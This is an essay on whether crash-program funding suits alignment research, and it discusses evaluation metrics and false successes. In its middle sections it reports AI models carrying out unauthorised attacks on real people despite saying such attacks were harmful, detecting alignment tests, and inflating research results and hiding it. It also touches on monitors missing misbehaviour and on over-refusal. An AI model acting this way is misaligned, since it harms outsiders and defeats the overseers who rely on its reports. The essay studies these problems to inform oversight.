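# Can Crash-Program Funding Work for Problems Without Clear Success Criteria?

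## Crash programs and what a success criterion does for them

A crash program is a research effort that accepts waste and high cost to reach a stated goal much sooner than ordinary research would. The best-known examples are the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, and Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to obtain COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In both cases, the people paying could find out whether the product worked. Other urgent problems have no clear test of success, and a hard case is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Anyone who wants to spend heavily and fast on alignment needs to know what the earlier programs relied on besides money.

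### Money, speed and rival routes

A crash program has a large budget, moves quickly, and has the authority to pursue several competing approaches to its goal at once. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which directed American civilian research during the Second World War, had all three features. Gross and Sampat (2021) use it as their model case in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy*.

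OSRD spent freely. It reimbursed overhead at 50 percent for universities and 100 percent for firms, often let firms keep their patents, and picked contractors more for the results they promised than for their price. Gross and Sampat defend this generosity by arguing that in a crisis, spending too much on research is likely to do far less harm than spending too little, so a funder who cannot work out the right amount should err on the side of spending more. Because time was short, OSRD paid for applied work that used existing knowledge. Its leaders held that the time for basic research is before a crisis. A government in a hurry may also build factories for a product before anyone knows that it works.

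The authority to fund competing approaches to the same problem is rarer than a big budget. A peacetime reviewer might well reject a second approach as duplication. OSRD's medical branch paid for a large effort to synthesize penicillin while also backing work to scale up natural production. The agency also invested in several methods of separating uranium isotopes, because nobody knew which would work on a large scale. A crash program also needs someone who can see the whole field. In the malaria program, where researchers studied thousands of compounds, OSRD surveyed the candidates and divided them among laboratories so that none would be missed or tested twice by accident.

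This evidence is limited because it comes from an effort that succeeded. In *Crisis Innovation*, Gross and Sampat (2022) list among their open questions whether failed crisis programs exist and what they could teach. They also agree with earlier scholars that the Manhattan Project may be relevant only to specific classes of problems. They think the OSRD approach applies more widely, since the agency ran many urgent projects from one centre. But those projects, too, produced things that soldiers and doctors could try out, such as radar sets and malaria drugs.

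### Who pays for failure

Push funding, such as grants, contracts and salaries, pays for research effort before results exist. Pull funding, such as prizes and purchase commitments, is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only for results. In Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market*, Christopher Snyder, a Dartmouth economist who helped design a large purchase commitment for vaccines, describes push as payment for attempts and pull as payment for success.

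A grant for Snyder's own work is a small example of push funding. The Sloan Foundation (2025) granted Dartmouth $966,417 for a team under Snyder to study how push and pull funding can promote innovation. The foundation will have spent the money even if the study produces nothing useful. *MSA Innovation Challenge 2023* describes an example of pull, a contest in which the Market Shaping Accelerator, a University of Chicago group, invited ideas for rewarding innovation in areas that markets neglect. The group gave first-round awards to 22 ideas on pandemic prevention and 17 on climate, and offered up to $1.5 million in prizes by the end. Entrants whose ideas lost had worked unpaid. The contest was not pure pull, though, because teams that reached the second round also received money and advice while they worked.

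The funder bears the risk of failure under push funding, while researchers bear most of it under pull funding. The Market Shaping Accelerator (2023) counts it as an advantage of pull that the money generally stays unspent until someone meets the goal. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*, add that people who bear the risk of failure can have stronger reasons to work hard toward the target. In a theoretical comparison, Sayed and Snyder find that pull selects firms with better odds of success but lets them collect extra profit because of both their costs and their odds.

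Pull funding also risks paying for the wrong thing. Clancy and colleagues describe a target so broad that most qualifying work is far from what society needed. Vague terms put researchers at risk too, because a funder can save money by declaring that their work fell short, and a court may have trouble deciding otherwise. Researchers who foresee this will hold back effort, which economists call the hold-up problem. A grant can therefore simply ask for work on pandemic preparedness, but a prize needs more specific terms, such as the universal vaccine Clancy and colleagues suggest, which must be at least 75 percent effective against two coronavirus genera.

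An exact target does not guarantee success, though. In 2007, Congress required American fuel suppliers to blend rising volumes of biofuel into the fuel supply, including corn ethanol and cellulosic ethanol, which is made from the fibrous parts of plants. Regulators could measure gallons of both equally well. Corn ethanol producers already had a mature process and met the schedule through 2022, but cellulosic ethanol producers still needed scientific advances and fell so far short that regulators repeatedly cut the required volumes. The clear target helped by making the failure visible early, but it did not produce those advances.

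### Three uses of a success criterion

A success criterion is the test a funder uses to decide whether someone has reached the goal. Researchers need it to know what to aim at. Many of its requirements come from the eventual users. For example, a radar set may have to run in freezing conditions, and a vaccine may have to keep without deep-freeze storage. An engineer who knows these requirements at the start can drop a design that would work well in the laboratory but fail in the field.

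A success criterion helps the funder decide which projects to stop. Running several routes at once makes sense only if someone later closes the worse ones. OSRD could keep up its rival methods of isotope separation until one proved successful because people could measure how much uranium each method separated. Without that measurement, parallel funding turns into permanent support for several camps, each with its own account of its progress. Smaller, intermediate tests serve the same purpose. After NASA withdrew a contract with Kistler Aerospace to resupply the International Space Station, it opened a competition that paid fixed sums only when a firm completed milestones the agency had defined beforehand. SpaceX, then a new entrant, developed its capabilities under that scheme.

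People who did not do the research, such as the doctor who gives an injection or the official who orders the doses, need the criterion to know when to act on the result. A poor criterion can waste the funder's money and time by misdirecting researchers or keeping a weak project alive. It does the most damage when it leads people to rely on something that does not work, because the loss can then fall on people who had no part in the program.

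### Four properties of a good criterion

Four properties determine how far a criterion can serve these uses, and they apply to a bomb, a vaccine or a prize contest alike.

1. The funder can state the criterion in advance. Pull funding cannot begin without this. Push funding can, but a funder who writes the test after seeing the results can nearly always find one that they pass.
2. Checking costs little compared with doing the work. The economist Richard Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, points to wind tunnels and pilot plants, with which engineers try out a design without building it at full scale. The lasting effects of a new way of teaching, by contrast, may take many years to appear.
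3. Passing the test is hard without solving the problem. Nelson quotes a National Research Council report on students who learn an idea for a test and go back to their old preconceptions outside the classroom.
4. The funder and the researchers both accept it. Otherwise a result only moves the argument along, as in the continuing dispute over breast cancer treatments, where Nelson blames the lack of sharp, persuasive evidence about what works.

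A criterion can have some of these properties but not others. A school examination is easy to announce in advance and easy to mark, and most parties accept it, yet a pupil can pass without understanding much. People can also get a clear test by switching to a different problem. Nelson complains that economics, his own discipline, does this. In his view, it becomes precise only by moving to "an arena far simpler than that in which we really are interested".

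### The moon and the ghetto

In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), Nelson took up a complaint from the Apollo years that the country could land people on the moon but not fix its schools. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) compares schooling with medicine instead. Doctors have learned to prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill or cripple people, while the way schools educate children has improved little.

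Nelson grants that money explains part of the difference, since drug companies neglect some tropical diseases because the patients are poor. But doctors also learned to cure Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer while prostate and breast cancers, which are common in rich countries, remained hard to cure. Nelson's tentative explanation in 2002 was feedback. A strong applied science tends to develop around a practice where people can run well-defined experiments and get clear, reliable results. Ships' crews learned that lime juice prevents scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamins, because almost nobody can get the instruction "swallow lime juice" badly wrong. By contrast, researchers report that a teaching method works in a laboratory school and then cannot reproduce its success elsewhere, partly because they cannot specify which features of the method mattered, and partly because each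 child's classmates and home life affect the outcome. Nelson thought that pouring resources into improving practice in a field with weak understanding was "a poor bet, and a likely waste of money". This view directly challenges crash funding, although he called his essay a very preliminary exploration.

### The Sarewitz-Nelson rules

In 2008 Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a science-policy scholar at Arizona State University, developed this idea in "Three Rules for Technological Fixes", published in *Nature*. A technological fix is a technology that relieves a social problem without first changing people or politics. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who promoted the concept, saw the Manhattan Project as its model case, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018).

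ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* sets out three rules for technological fixes. The technology must largely contain the causal link between problem and solution. People must be able to assess its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves an existing standardised technical core.

Vaccination meets all three. Nearly everything needed for it to work is in the dose, so it works even within what Sarewitz and Nelson call "a notoriously dysfunctional health care system". People have opposed vaccines from the beginning, but the benefit is hard to dispute, and researchers have been improving the same basic device for more than two centuries. Teaching reading has no such device, and no method has gained lasting or widespread dominance. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that results had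 improved, even over a century.

Of Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules, only the one about unambiguous criteria concerns the test of success. They value it because doctors, parents, school districts, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate when the benefit is plain, and this coordination is what matters most in a crash program. The other two rules concern whether the problem is ripe for a technical solution. When a problem doesn't meet the rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to present research as a long-term search for fundamental knowledge and new approaches, with a significant chance of failure, but nobody would launch a crash program on that description.

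Vaccines and reading illustrate the rules well, but they are weak tests because their histories were already known. Sarewitz and Nelson also applied the rules to climate change, where the outcome was still open. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* reports their conclusion that research should concentrate on capturing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low- or zero-emission energy. That advice looks weaker now that solar power has become far cheaper and spread across the world, while air capture remains a small industry. A defender could reply that solar cells satisfy the rules too, since they have a standard core and a price per watt that anyone can read. In that case Sarewitz and Nelson misapplied the rules, which are loose enough to make such mistakes easy.

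In *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules*, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) tried to apply the rules more systematically. They argue that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for technical progress. Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery with no body of theory and no standard core to improve, and in a field full of surprises no set of conditions can guarantee an advance. They therefore use the rules to screen out poor routes. Experts rate each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. For a cautious decision-maker, a rating *p* becomes 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which stays low until the rating is fairly good. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three results, so a zero on any rule makes the score zero. A second formula suits a decision-maker who is desperate for a solution and gains confidence from slight evidence. The funder then backs,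 in parallel, every route that reaches a chosen threshold.

Almudi and colleagues give two examples, using ratings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for low, medium and high. Under the cautious formula, synthetic dyes score 0.90 and natural dyes 0.18, which fits the success of synthetic dyes over natural ones in the late nineteenth century. Of five ways to store electricity on a large scale, only batteries reach the threshold of 0.5. They score exactly 0.5, as does any technology with three medium ratings. Under the less cautious formula, pumped hydropower also reaches the threshold. But Almudi and colleagues assigned all these ratings themselves, for illustration, and they rated the dyes more than a century after the outcome was known. They gave batteries only medium ratings on the grounds that large-scale battery storage was physically unfeasible, but utilities have since built it.

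Sarewitz and Nelson argued for the rules, and Almudi and colleagues formalised them, but neither article tests them. A test would require rating programs against the rules before their outcomes were known, in a sample that included many failures. The four properties of a success criterion are also untested, and a crash program that succeeded without one of them would be evidence against the list.

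## Why progress in alignment research is hard to check

Alignment research aims to produce AI systems that reliably behave as intended, even when nobody can check them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) adds that these systems should respect the limits people have given them. Researchers design training methods, look for ways to supervise AI on tasks that are too hard for people, and study the inner workings of models (interpretability). A funder can easily state the aim in advance, but it is much harder to find a test that takes few resources compared with the research, that a misaligned system can't pass, and that researchers accept.

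Much of the difficulty is in checking that a model behaves reliably. A company may run a model in millions of conversations and let it work alone for days, but testers see only a small sample of situations that they thought of beforehand.

### What a model answers and what it does

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise with a live internet connection. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's own models, did so in nine of its 43 runs, so a tester who watched only one of them would probably have seen nothing wrong. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real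 software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI then replayed the worst run in a simulator, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary, because they can hold only a limited amount of text. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission and inserted up to 16 statements suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. They let the model continue its task from each version. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

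With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 statements in place. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An examiner who had only questioned Mythos 5 would therefore have passed it. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between answer and action.

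Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's alignment training carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not confirm this without details of the training. They also found that, when asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave plainly invalid reasons, all of which favoured the answer that would let it continue. In 90 percent of its responses, it cited a project file suggesting that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. In 12 percent, it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial.

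Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. If that reasoning wrongly concludes that an attack is harmless, whoever reads it may agree. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour was, and ran eight models through them several times. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for runs in which it did not try, the most common explanation in its written reasoning.

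| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
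| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mainly because it predicted that the attack would fail. It might well attack if the attack were easier. A funder who paid for a low attack rate would have rewarded both results equally.

### Models that notice the test

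Anthropic's later models had lower attack rates, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of samples while working, but when AISI asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. Models that suspect such a test generally do not attack, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

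Clinical trials do not have this problem, because vaccines and viruses cannot detect that they are in a trial. In alignment, improving a model can make the test of it unreliable. UK AISI had already acknowledged a related weakness when it tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues reported no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models frequently refused the work. UK AISI called the evidence encouraging but warned that its method might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages only when confident of success.

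A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting an alignment test. This can distort results in the opposite direction, because a model that believes no real person is at risk may attack more readily than it would outside the test. GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent attack rate is hard to interpret, and AISI left it out of the main analysis of the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that bad behaviour should not be ignored whenever a model thinks it is in a simulation, because in July the model called its targets simulated when they were real. OpenAI has found such beliefs in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was also real.

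More realistic tests would help with both problems, but testers would have to keep improving them as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. The evidence about whether models suspect a test comes from their own written reasoning and answers, which AISI could not independently verify.

### Systems that do not exist yet

Developers need alignment methods that will still work on systems more capable than today's, and they can't test those systems in advance. A wind tunnel is useful because engineers know how to convert the forces on a small model into forces on the full-sized aircraft. Alignment researchers have no comparable rule for converting results on one generation of AI into predictions about the next.

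AISI's results show that such predictions can quickly go wrong. Among OpenAI's models, attempted delivery rose from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rate rose from 8 percent for Opus 4.8 to 60 percent for Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero. Part of the rise may come from ability alone, since more capable models can get past practical barriers that made earlier models give up before attacking.

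More capable systems will produce work that people find harder to judge. Training that rewards good answers depends on people recognising which answers are good. Researchers can imitate this future situation by having weaker models or non-experts supervise stronger models, but they must then argue that the imitation resembles the real case without having a real case to compare it with. Waiting for one would allow a better test, but by then a mistake could do far more harm.

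### Safety benchmarks and general capability

A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is the closest thing the field has to a ready-made success criterion. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides how capable a model is. If they don't, a developer can raise its safety scores by training a larger model and present the result as safety research, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

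The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculated the first principal component, which is the direction along which the models differ most. A model's position along this direction is its capability score, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the test results. The researchers then used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100 percent when two rankings match exactly and −100 percent when one reverses the other.

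For comparison, the average correlation between the capability tests was 67.5 percent, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. In the examples below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
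| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful or power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The benchmarks with high correlations mostly test what a model knows. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what it tends to do, and more capable models did worse on both. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because the choice of formula alone can change the result. On the same language test, two common measures of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) had correlations with accuracy of 95.5 and 20.1 percent.

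A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability is a bad target for alignment money, because developers would have raised those scores anyway by making their models more capable. The benchmark may still measure something useful, since a more knowledgeable model may really repeat fewer falsehoods. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A badly designed test can give scores that are unrelated to capability or anything else.

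Later researchers have mostly tested models' behaviour instead of their knowledge, and they find weaker links with capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between users' ratings of a model's general quality and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between capability and misalignment shrank in magnitude from 0.45 to 0.16 when the researchers enlarged their sample from 21 models to 40. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on which organisation had made them, which suggests that developers' choices matter. One test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) could no longer distinguish between the top-scoring models, because 11 of 22 models refused every request.

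So the 2024 complaint applies less to newer tests, but these have a different weakness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability concept rank models in similar orders, while those labelled with the same safety concept do not. The paper cautions that the benchmarks may be sound and the concepts may have several parts. Either way, a model's rank for "safety" depends on which test the funder picks.

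Researchers have not settled how many distinct traits alignment tests measure. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), honesty, resistance to manipulation and similar behaviours tend to go together across models, which may reflect one general trait. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds three abilities across eight benchmarks and 134 models. One is strictness in refusing requests, and models that score well on it also tend to refuse harmless ones. According to *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), even HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, does not isolate one tendency to refuse harmful requests. These studies used different tests and models, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a funder could not confidently use them to set a target.

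### Disagreement about which problems count

Safety benchmarks are unreliable partly because researchers do not agree on what they should measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, found that only 38 percent of safety benchmarks explicitly base their definitions on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. It also found that 68 percent test a single exchange with a model. Such a test would miss a failure like the one in July 2026, which developed over a long task.

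Researchers disagree even about the value of scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Its supporters consider it essential because people will otherwise be unable to give such systems useful feedback. Ren and colleagues argue that its benchmarks measure general capability and that many of its methods are repackaged ways to make models better at answering questions. They would define safety research as work whose progress can be measured separately from general capability. Funders could use this definition, but it could exclude a method that makes models both safer and more useful, and supporters of scalable oversight have no reason to accept it. The philosophers Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung go further and doubt that alignment is a single technical problem with a definite solution.

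This disagreement is more serious for a crash program than ordinary scientific rivalry. Wartime researchers disagreed about how to separate uranium isotopes but agreed on which isotope they needed, whereas one alignment group may think another's best result solves the wrong problem.

### Judging the research itself

A funder who can't measure alignment directly might ask experts to judge the research. Machine learning researchers already judge each other's work through peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, tested how consistent this process is by giving some papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (summarised in Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

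Kirgis and colleagues wanted a more careful judgement of research by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the "personas" that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data differ from a model's earlier data. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and extra computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers.

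The graders gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, but they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the negative results as substantial findings. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but they were confident in their verdicts. A second trial of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol showed nearly all the same failings.

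The agents could also call on AI reviewers. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents added caveats instead of changing course. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the stricter reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

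*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that had a numerical target. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each of computing on specialised chips and asked them to invent a method for training language models. It compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for that. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

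Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the result. When reporting their results, Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both also presented existing ideas as largely new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the human paper, got the highest score by adapting part of the published method without acknowledging it.

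Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating and found no significant case of it. Their agents tended to abandon attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. The results may differ because Epoch's models had a score to raise while Kirgis's agents had to satisfy critical readers, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Epoch's researchers could find the inflated results because they had a score, a known human result and the models' working notes, whereas someone checking a new idea in alignment would often have only the notes.

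A crash program could pay for thousands of such projects at once. In the Kirgis study, experts needed days to grade each paper, which is one reason it covered only two papers. If AI agents make research much cheaper to produce, expert judgement becomes the scarce resource, and money alone can't quickly increase the supply.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

Some researchers are more hopeful, because people can often recognise good work that they could not have done themselves. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, defended a plan to have AI systems do alignment research while people evaluated it in *Why I'm Optimistic about Our Alignment Approach* (2022). He pointed out that a buyer can compare two smartphones without being able to build one, and that reviewing a scientific paper takes far less effort than writing it, even if reviews are noisy. AI assistants could also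 point out flaws that people would miss. Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, also argued in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research and development.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation in General* (2022), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth disputed the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. People often support this claim with NP, a class of mathematical problems that includes many puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Wentworth replied that mathematicians define NP by the ease of checking its solutions, so these examples can't show that checking is easy elsewhere. He has also used portable air conditioners as an everyday example. A model with a single hose blows air out of the house, which draws warm air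 in from outside, but buyers feel the cold air in front of it and rate it highly. Christiano thought Wentworth exaggerated the defect, but their difficulty in agreeing on how well a household appliance works gives some support to Wentworth's point.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that most people entering alignment research can't tell good work from bad, and that funders can't either. He also doubted that people could safely check a plan from a system much more capable than themselves, since they would not foresee all the plan's effects.

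Experts in the AI research studies had little difficulty rejecting poor papers, which supports Leike and Christiano on that point. But neither study included a good paper, so they don't show whether the judges could handle the harder task of telling a good paper from one that is persuasive but wrong. Alignment researchers have also long disagreed about each other's work, which counts against the optimistic view. If this research were easy to judge, they should have settled more of those disagreements by now. Leike's AI assistants might help, but people would need some way to know that the assistants were honest and competent.

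In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, distinguishes three kinds of alignment work. Some tries to improve a measurable score, and some resembles ordinary experimental science, where other researchers can repeat an experiment and examine its design. Conceptual work, such as an argument about how a system more capable than its supervisors would behave, often can't be settled by experiments or formal proofs. Carlsmith expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate, and he hopes that progress on measurable work will help people build AI systems they can trust with the rest. This division fits the evidence better than a single answer for the whole field, though Epoch's experience suggests that even measurable scores need careful checking.

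### What people can check now

Failures are the easiest results to check, because a single transcript can show that a model will attack an innocent programmer. Researchers can't rule out such an attack by collecting transcripts without one, however many they collect. A funder can therefore have some confidence in paying researchers to find new failures, if the tests are realistic enough to matter.

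Researchers can check whether a method reduces a particular fault in an existing model by running the model with and without the method, varying the situations, and letting other laboratories repeat the experiment. They get clearer answers when they plant a flaw in a model themselves, as in auditing games, or when they can prove a mathematical claim. But developers cannot infer from any of these results whether the method will work on a more capable system that recognises the test.

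Interpretability once seemed to offer a way around that problem, because a complete account of how a model works would let people look for bad intentions directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. In *Interpretability Team Priorities Update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic explained that the company's interpretability team had stopped making such an account its main focus because it had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were proving workable. The team now favours safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in its products and systems.

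The change also makes the team's progress easier to judge. A developer can count how many known cases of bad behaviour a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises, but researchers might never agree that an explanation of a whole model is complete. But this count covers only misbehaviour that someone has already found or planted, and Lindsey's team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

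## When a result that only looks successful is worse than none

A funder who has no perfect test of alignment may still pay researchers to pass an imperfect one. Some methods will be false successes, which pass the test without solving the problem. When no method has passed, a developer knows the problem is still open and has a reason to hold back. After a false success, the same developer may deploy a dangerous system believing it is safe. The harm depends on how often unsound methods pass and what people do afterwards.

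### The odds behind a pass

A small model with invented numbers, meant only as an illustration, makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that a share *p* of proposed solutions is sound, that sound ones pass the test with probability *s*, and that unsound ones pass with probability *f*, the false-pass rate. The chance that a solution is sound, given that it passed, is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

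Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and 90 percent of those, or 45, pass. If 5 percent of the 950 unsound proposals also pass, that adds about 48, so a proposal that has passed is slightly more likely to be unsound than sound. The table gives the results for three false-pass rates.

| False-pass rate | Chance that a passing solution is sound | Unsound passes per sound pass | Chance that at least one of 20 unsound solutions passes |
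|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 5% | 49% | 1.1 | 64% |
| 20% | 19% | 4.2 | 99% |

Acting on a pass is worthwhile only if the benefit of a sound solution, divided by the harm of trusting an unsound one, exceeds the number of unsound passes per sound pass. If 20 percent of unsound solutions pass, the benefit must be more than 4.2 times the harm. In alignment, the harm could easily exceed the benefit. If it were 100 times the benefit, acting on a pass would make sense only if fewer than about one in 2,100 unsound solutions passed.

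*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applied the same formula to medical research. In one example, geneticists test 100,000 gene variants, of which about ten affect the risk of schizophrenia. Their statistical test is fairly good, but a positive result has only about a 0.12 percent chance of being true because so few of the variants affect the risk. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have called Ioannidis's assumptions pessimistic. His framework also treats every hypothesis as simply true or false, whereas an alignment method might work in some situations and fail in others. Nobody knows *p* or *f* for alignment research either, so we can use the model to see which factors matter, but not to estimate how large the danger is.

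### What a crash program does to the odds

A crash program funds many parallel attempts, which makes it much more likely that at least one will pass. If an unsound attempt has a 5 percent chance of passing, a single one will usually fail, and everyone can see that the problem is still open. With twenty independent unsound attempts, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one team will have a method to announce. The extra attempts do not by themselves make any particular pass less trustworthy, because sound solutions multiply along with unsound ones.

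A pass is weaker evidence if twenty teams test the same method and the funder hears only about the passes, because an unsound method gets twenty chances to pass by luck. With the numbers above, by Ioannidis's formula for this case, the chance that the method is sound falls from 49 percent to about 8 percent. A funder can avoid this by requiring every team to report its failures.

Paying people to pass a test also raises the false-pass rate. They may choose easier conditions, repeat an experiment until it works, or learn which weaknesses the judges overlook. Ioannidis represents this as the share of failures that researchers turn into reported successes. Even a share of one tenth lowers the 49 percent to 25 percent. He expects claims to be less reliable in fields with large financial interests and in "hot" fields where many teams compete, and a well-funded crash program would create both conditions.

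AI agents could raise the rate of false passes without any intention to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training agents to produce work that reviewers accept removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes. Twenty perfectly correlated attempts are no more likely than one to produce a false pass, but if one passes falsely, they all do, and their agreement looks like strong confirmation. Bowkis and colleagues warn that the result could be "compelling but catastrophically misleading safety assessments". Their claims about future research rest on argument rather than measurement.

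One remedy is to repeat the test. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, showed that replication makes a positive finding more likely to be true. In the example above, a second independent pass would raise the chance from 49 percent to 94 percent. But the second test must not be open to the same error as the first. If a model passes the first test because it detects that it is being tested, it may well detect the second test too.

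### Live virus in a licensed vaccine

False successes have killed people even in medicine, which has much better tests than alignment research. In 1955, some lots of Jonas Salk's new polio vaccine made by Cutter Laboratories gave people polio. Manufacturers made the vaccine by treating poliovirus with formaldehyde until it could no longer cause disease but could still produce immunity. Every lot was supposed to be free of live virus.

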